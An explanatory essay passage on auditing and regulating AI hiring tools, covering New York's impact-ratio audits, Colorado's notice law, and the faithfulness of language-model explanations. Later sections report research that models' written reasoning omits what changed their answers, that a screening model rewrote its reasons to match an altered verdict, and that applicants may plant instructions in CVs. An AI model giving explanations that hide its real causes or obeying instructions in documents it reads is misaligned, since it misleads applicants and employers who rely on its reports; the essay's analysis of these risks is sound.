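An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also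 tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. It does not have to offer them another way to apply.

The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 40 of the men and 25 of the women:

impact ratio for women = (25 / 100) / (40 / 100) = 0.625

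The auditor does the same sum for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for women in the example is 0.625, well below that threshold, and 32 of them would have had to advance to reach it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that an employer does not have to act on the result. The employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although someone might sue it under other laws against discrimination.

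None of the 75 rejected women can tell from the ratio whether she would have advanced had the rates been equal. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 15 more of them would have got through, but the audit doesn't identify which 15. It also doesn't show why the rates differed. The cause might be a difference in relevant experience or a penalty for career breaks.

### What the ratio can hide

Some tools score every applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women did, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the employer could comply with the law by publishing 0.92.

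Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. But the results were often uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that everyone whose details were missing belonged to the group in question. If the tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x people did not give their details, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

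s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose another 50 people in the example had not stated their sex. If all of them were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 25/150 (17%) to 75/150 (50%). The men's rate is 40%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.25, and the tool might treat women even worse than it seems to or might favour them. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios they examined could be below 0.8. If the missing people were instead divided among the groups in the same way as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

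In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio considerably. In a sample audit that DCWP includes in its rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the reason, the group's size, and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can then make the comparison themselves, though it may mean little with so few people.

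The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit. Several employers using the same tool can pool their records, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. An auditor with too few real records may use test data, which in some audits consisted of scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually look fair to every group, however the tool treats real applicants.

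### How employers can leave themselves out

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to handle applications.

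Outsiders cannot establish whether most employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DCWP's rule limits this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and a written test 30% each. The law then requires an audit. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and experience, the law no longer requires one, even though the same tool still helps decide who gets an interview. The employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the result that a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer is breaking the law, has decided that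 the law does not apply to it, or does not use such a tool.

The published results look better than they should, because an employer that gets a bad result has a reason to give the tool less weight or withhold the result. Publishing it could help someone sue the employer. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

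The city did little to find out which employers were covered. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed what 32 companies published and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

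DCWP had received very few complaints, but this is poor evidence that employers were complying. Some calls were misdirected, and the department also asks people who complain to name the tool and describe the suspected violation, which applicants can hardly do if the employer has posted no notice.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. More inspections would catch employers that hide a bad audit, but would not help with an employer that has lawfully reduced its tool's weight to 30%.

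### What Colorado will require

Colorado has chosen to inform the individual applicant instead. Its governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader AI law on high-risk systems. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

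The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers hiring, lending, housing, education, insurance and several other fields. It applies whenever a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so the New York employer that reduced its tool's weight to 30% would still be covered. Within 30 days of turning someone down, the employer must provide:

- a plain description of the decision and the part the tool played in it
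- a simple way to ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's right to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable

The law does not expressly require reasons, though people often describe it as a duty to explain decisions. An employer might comply by writing, "We did not select you for an interview. A program scored all applications, and we interviewed the people with the highest scores." An American lender could not lawfully send a letter like that.

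The person who reconsiders a decision must still have enough information to understand the main factors behind the tool's output. Applicants have no right to see those factors, so they may ask for a review without knowing what to dispute. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the notices must contain. The legislature expressly allowed the notices' content to vary by field, so the rules could still require more of employers.

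The law also leaves out tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or similar judgement that influences the outcome. This is a significant gap for language models. If a model condenses a three-page CV into five lines and drops the applicant's only relevant certificate, the recruiter may reject the applicant without knowing the certificate existed, and the employer could argue that it owed the applicant no notice.

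Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and employers usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The law doesn't require a group audit, so an applicant can learn that a tool scored them but not how it scored women or Black applicants in general.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different choices other states have made. In January 2026, Illinois began prohibiting employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, while the federal government was removing that standard from its credit rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices. Legislators dropped a requirement in an earlier version of the bill that employers state the core reasons for a rejection.

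### A plausible reason and a faithful one

A language model seems to make it easy to provide reasons. An employer can have it read a CV, give a verdict and write a paragraph explaining why. The applicant can understand that paragraph, whereas few of Houston's teachers could have understood the equations behind their ratings.

A language model's explanation of its verdict is plausible if it gives a sensible reason for the verdict, and faithful if it accurately reports what caused it. A model could reject an applicant partly because of their name and then write that they lack leadership experience. If the CV does show little leadership experience, the explanation is true, but it is not why the model rejected them. The applicant might spend a year gaining that experience and be rejected again. They would also be unlikely to suspect discrimination.

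*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes between an incomplete explanation, which leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one, which cites something that did not. In its example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man who is highly intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The model estimates a 74% chance that the woman is better qualified. It could cite her wish to help people as the reason, but a reader can't tell from that whether her age or sex also influenced the estimate.

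Researchers can test whether a detail affects a model's answer by changing only that detail and running the model again. Suppose an employer makes two copies of each of 100 CVs, differing only in the name. The model may give different answers even to identical CVs, so the employer also runs one copy from each pair twice.

| Comparison | Pairs with different verdicts | Explanations that mention the name |
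|---|---|---|
| Same CV and same name, run twice | 4 of 100 | 0 |
| Same CV with a different name | 16 of 100 | 0 |

The name probably accounts for about 12 of the 16 changes, and no explanation mentions it, so some of the explanations must be incomplete, but the employer doesn't know which. To check a particular applicant, the employer could run each version of the CV 50 times. If the model shortlists the CV 45 times under one name and 20 times under the other, the name clearly affects that applicant's chances.

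This can reveal that some people are losing interviews because of their names even when a group audit finds no disparity. If half of the changes favoured each name, both groups would advance at the same rate and the impact ratio would be 1.

The test has limits too, since it detects only the influences someone thinks to check. A name is easy to swap, but a university or sports club can also suggest an applicant's background, and changing the university may change how qualified the applicant is.

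### What the experiments found

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models for racial and gender bias in hiring. They used commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several freely available ones. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks found that this stopped working when they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

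The models also became biased when they had to infer a candidate's background from clues such as the candidate's college. The step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering showed no sign of this bias, so an employer that checked it for discrimination would have found nothing wrong. An audit whose test data left out the realistic details could also have missed the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These percentages may not hold for the systems that employers use today, because both models are now old and the questions were not hiring decisions. But the results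 show that a model can produce long written reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

Bias in hiring verdicts varies between models. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The best had a lowest impact ratio of 0.809 between racial groups and 0.773 for combinations of race and sex. A specialised hiring model scored 0.957 and 0.906, and was also more accurate. The researchers had an interest in this result because their own company made the specialised model. Still, it is evidence that employers need not accept more bias to get better predictions.

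A model can also make fair decisions but explain them unfairly. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model rejects two equally qualified candidates. It tells the one with a typically white man's name which experience he lacks and encourages him to try again. It gives the one with a typically Black woman's name a single sentence saying that she does not meet the requirements. A group audit would find no difference, since both were rejected. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the language models that processed loan applications treated minority neighbourhoods unequally in a similar way.

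A model can also change its reasons to fit the verdict. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested attempts to influence a model that screens CVs. In one example, a member of the employer's staff got the model to change a rejection to a place on the shortlist. The model also changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met" and gave a new explanation, although the CV was the same. In other cases, the verdict changed but the reasons didn't, so the two contradicted each other. A careful reader can notice such a contradiction, but when the model rewrites its reasons to match the new verdict, the file looks consistent.

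### Making the screening checkable

Employers can avoid much of this by not asking the model for a verdict. Suppose a company needs a bookkeeper. It writes down three criteria, and the model answers one question about each, quoting the part of the CV it relied on. Ordinary software then adds up the points, and the company interviews everyone who scores at least four out of five points.

| Criterion | Model's answer | Quoted from the CV | Points |
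|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of bookkeeping | Yes | "Bookkeeper, 2019–2023" | 2 of 2 |
| Payroll experience | No | Nothing found | 0 of 2 |
| Spanish | Yes | "Fluent in Spanish" | 1 of 1 |
| Total | | | 3 of 5 |

An applicant who received this table could point out that their CV says they "ran the monthly wages", which is payroll experience. Those two points would have got them an interview. They don't need to know how the model works, because a person can compare the answer with the CV. They could not have checked a general verdict such as "not a strong fit".

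The separate questions don't show why the model missed the line about wages, or whether it would have given a more favourable answer for someone with a different name. The employer can remove names before the model reads the CVs and repeat the name test for each question, although other clues will remain in the CVs. Narrow criteria can also exclude people whose strengths nobody anticipated, such as an applicant who has run a small business but never held the title of bookkeeper.

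A record of everything that went into the model would expose the kind of interference that *Can AI Judge You?* describes. The record should include the CV, the instructions, any later requests by staff and the version of the model. Colorado will make employers keep records for at least three years, which is long enough for most disputes. But a record of inputs and outputs doesn't explain how the model got from one to the other, and if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can run the case again.

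Applicants may also try to interfere by putting instructions to the model in their CVs. *Can AI Judge You?* recommends clearly marking where the CV begins and ends, so that the model is less likely to follow instructions inside it. The table offers further protection, because nobody would accept "shortlist this candidate" as evidence that an applicant speaks Spanish.

The points rule is the easiest part to make transparent, because the score follows from the recorded answers and anyone can redo the sum. The employer would still have to justify counting payroll experience twice as much as Spanish, and calculate the impact ratios to check whether the criteria shut out a particular group.

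*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version of the same division of labour. A language model extracts facts from documents, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how factors affect one another's probabilities, draws the conclusion. Experts specify the network in advance, so people can inspect it and dispute particular links. If the extracted facts are inconsistent, the network sends a query back to the language model. Unlike a simple sum, the network could account for uncertainty and for interactions between factors.

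Leonelli illustrates the idea with a decision about welfare benefits but has not shown that it works in practice. He acknowledges that the weakest part is the step from language to fixed categories. If the language model is wrong about whether running the monthly wages for a family restaurant counts as payroll experience, even a perfectly transparent network will give the wrong answer.

### Starting with what recruiters need to know

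The table suits an applicant who wants to find a mistake. A recruiter searching thousands of profiles has a different problem, because they never see most of the people the software ranks low.

Mona Sloane, Julia Stoyanovich and three co-authors studied this profession in *Introducing Contextual Transparency for Automated Decision Systems* (2023). They argue that no single disclosure can be perfect for everyone, so designers should start with a particular profession and the decisions its members make. Social scientists find out how they work and what they need to know. Engineers then work out what the system can report, and information designers present it in a usable form.

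Their example is software such as LinkedIn Recruiter, which ranks possible candidates in response to a search. Drawing on an ongoing study of recruiters, they designed a prototype "nutritional label", named after the panel on packaged food. For example, a recruiter who knew that the ranking favoured people likely to answer messages could look further down the list for a specialist who rarely replies. A list of the model's parameters would not help the recruiter do this.

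This is a good way to avoid repeating the problem with the American medical labels, which the government abolished partly because doctors rarely opened them. But the prototype did not show whether recruiters would use the label or choose better candidates with it. A label that helps recruiters find suitable candidates faster may also omit what rejected candidates most want to know, and employers have little reason to add it. Someone would have to study job seekers with the same care, and the law would probably have to require the label that resulted.
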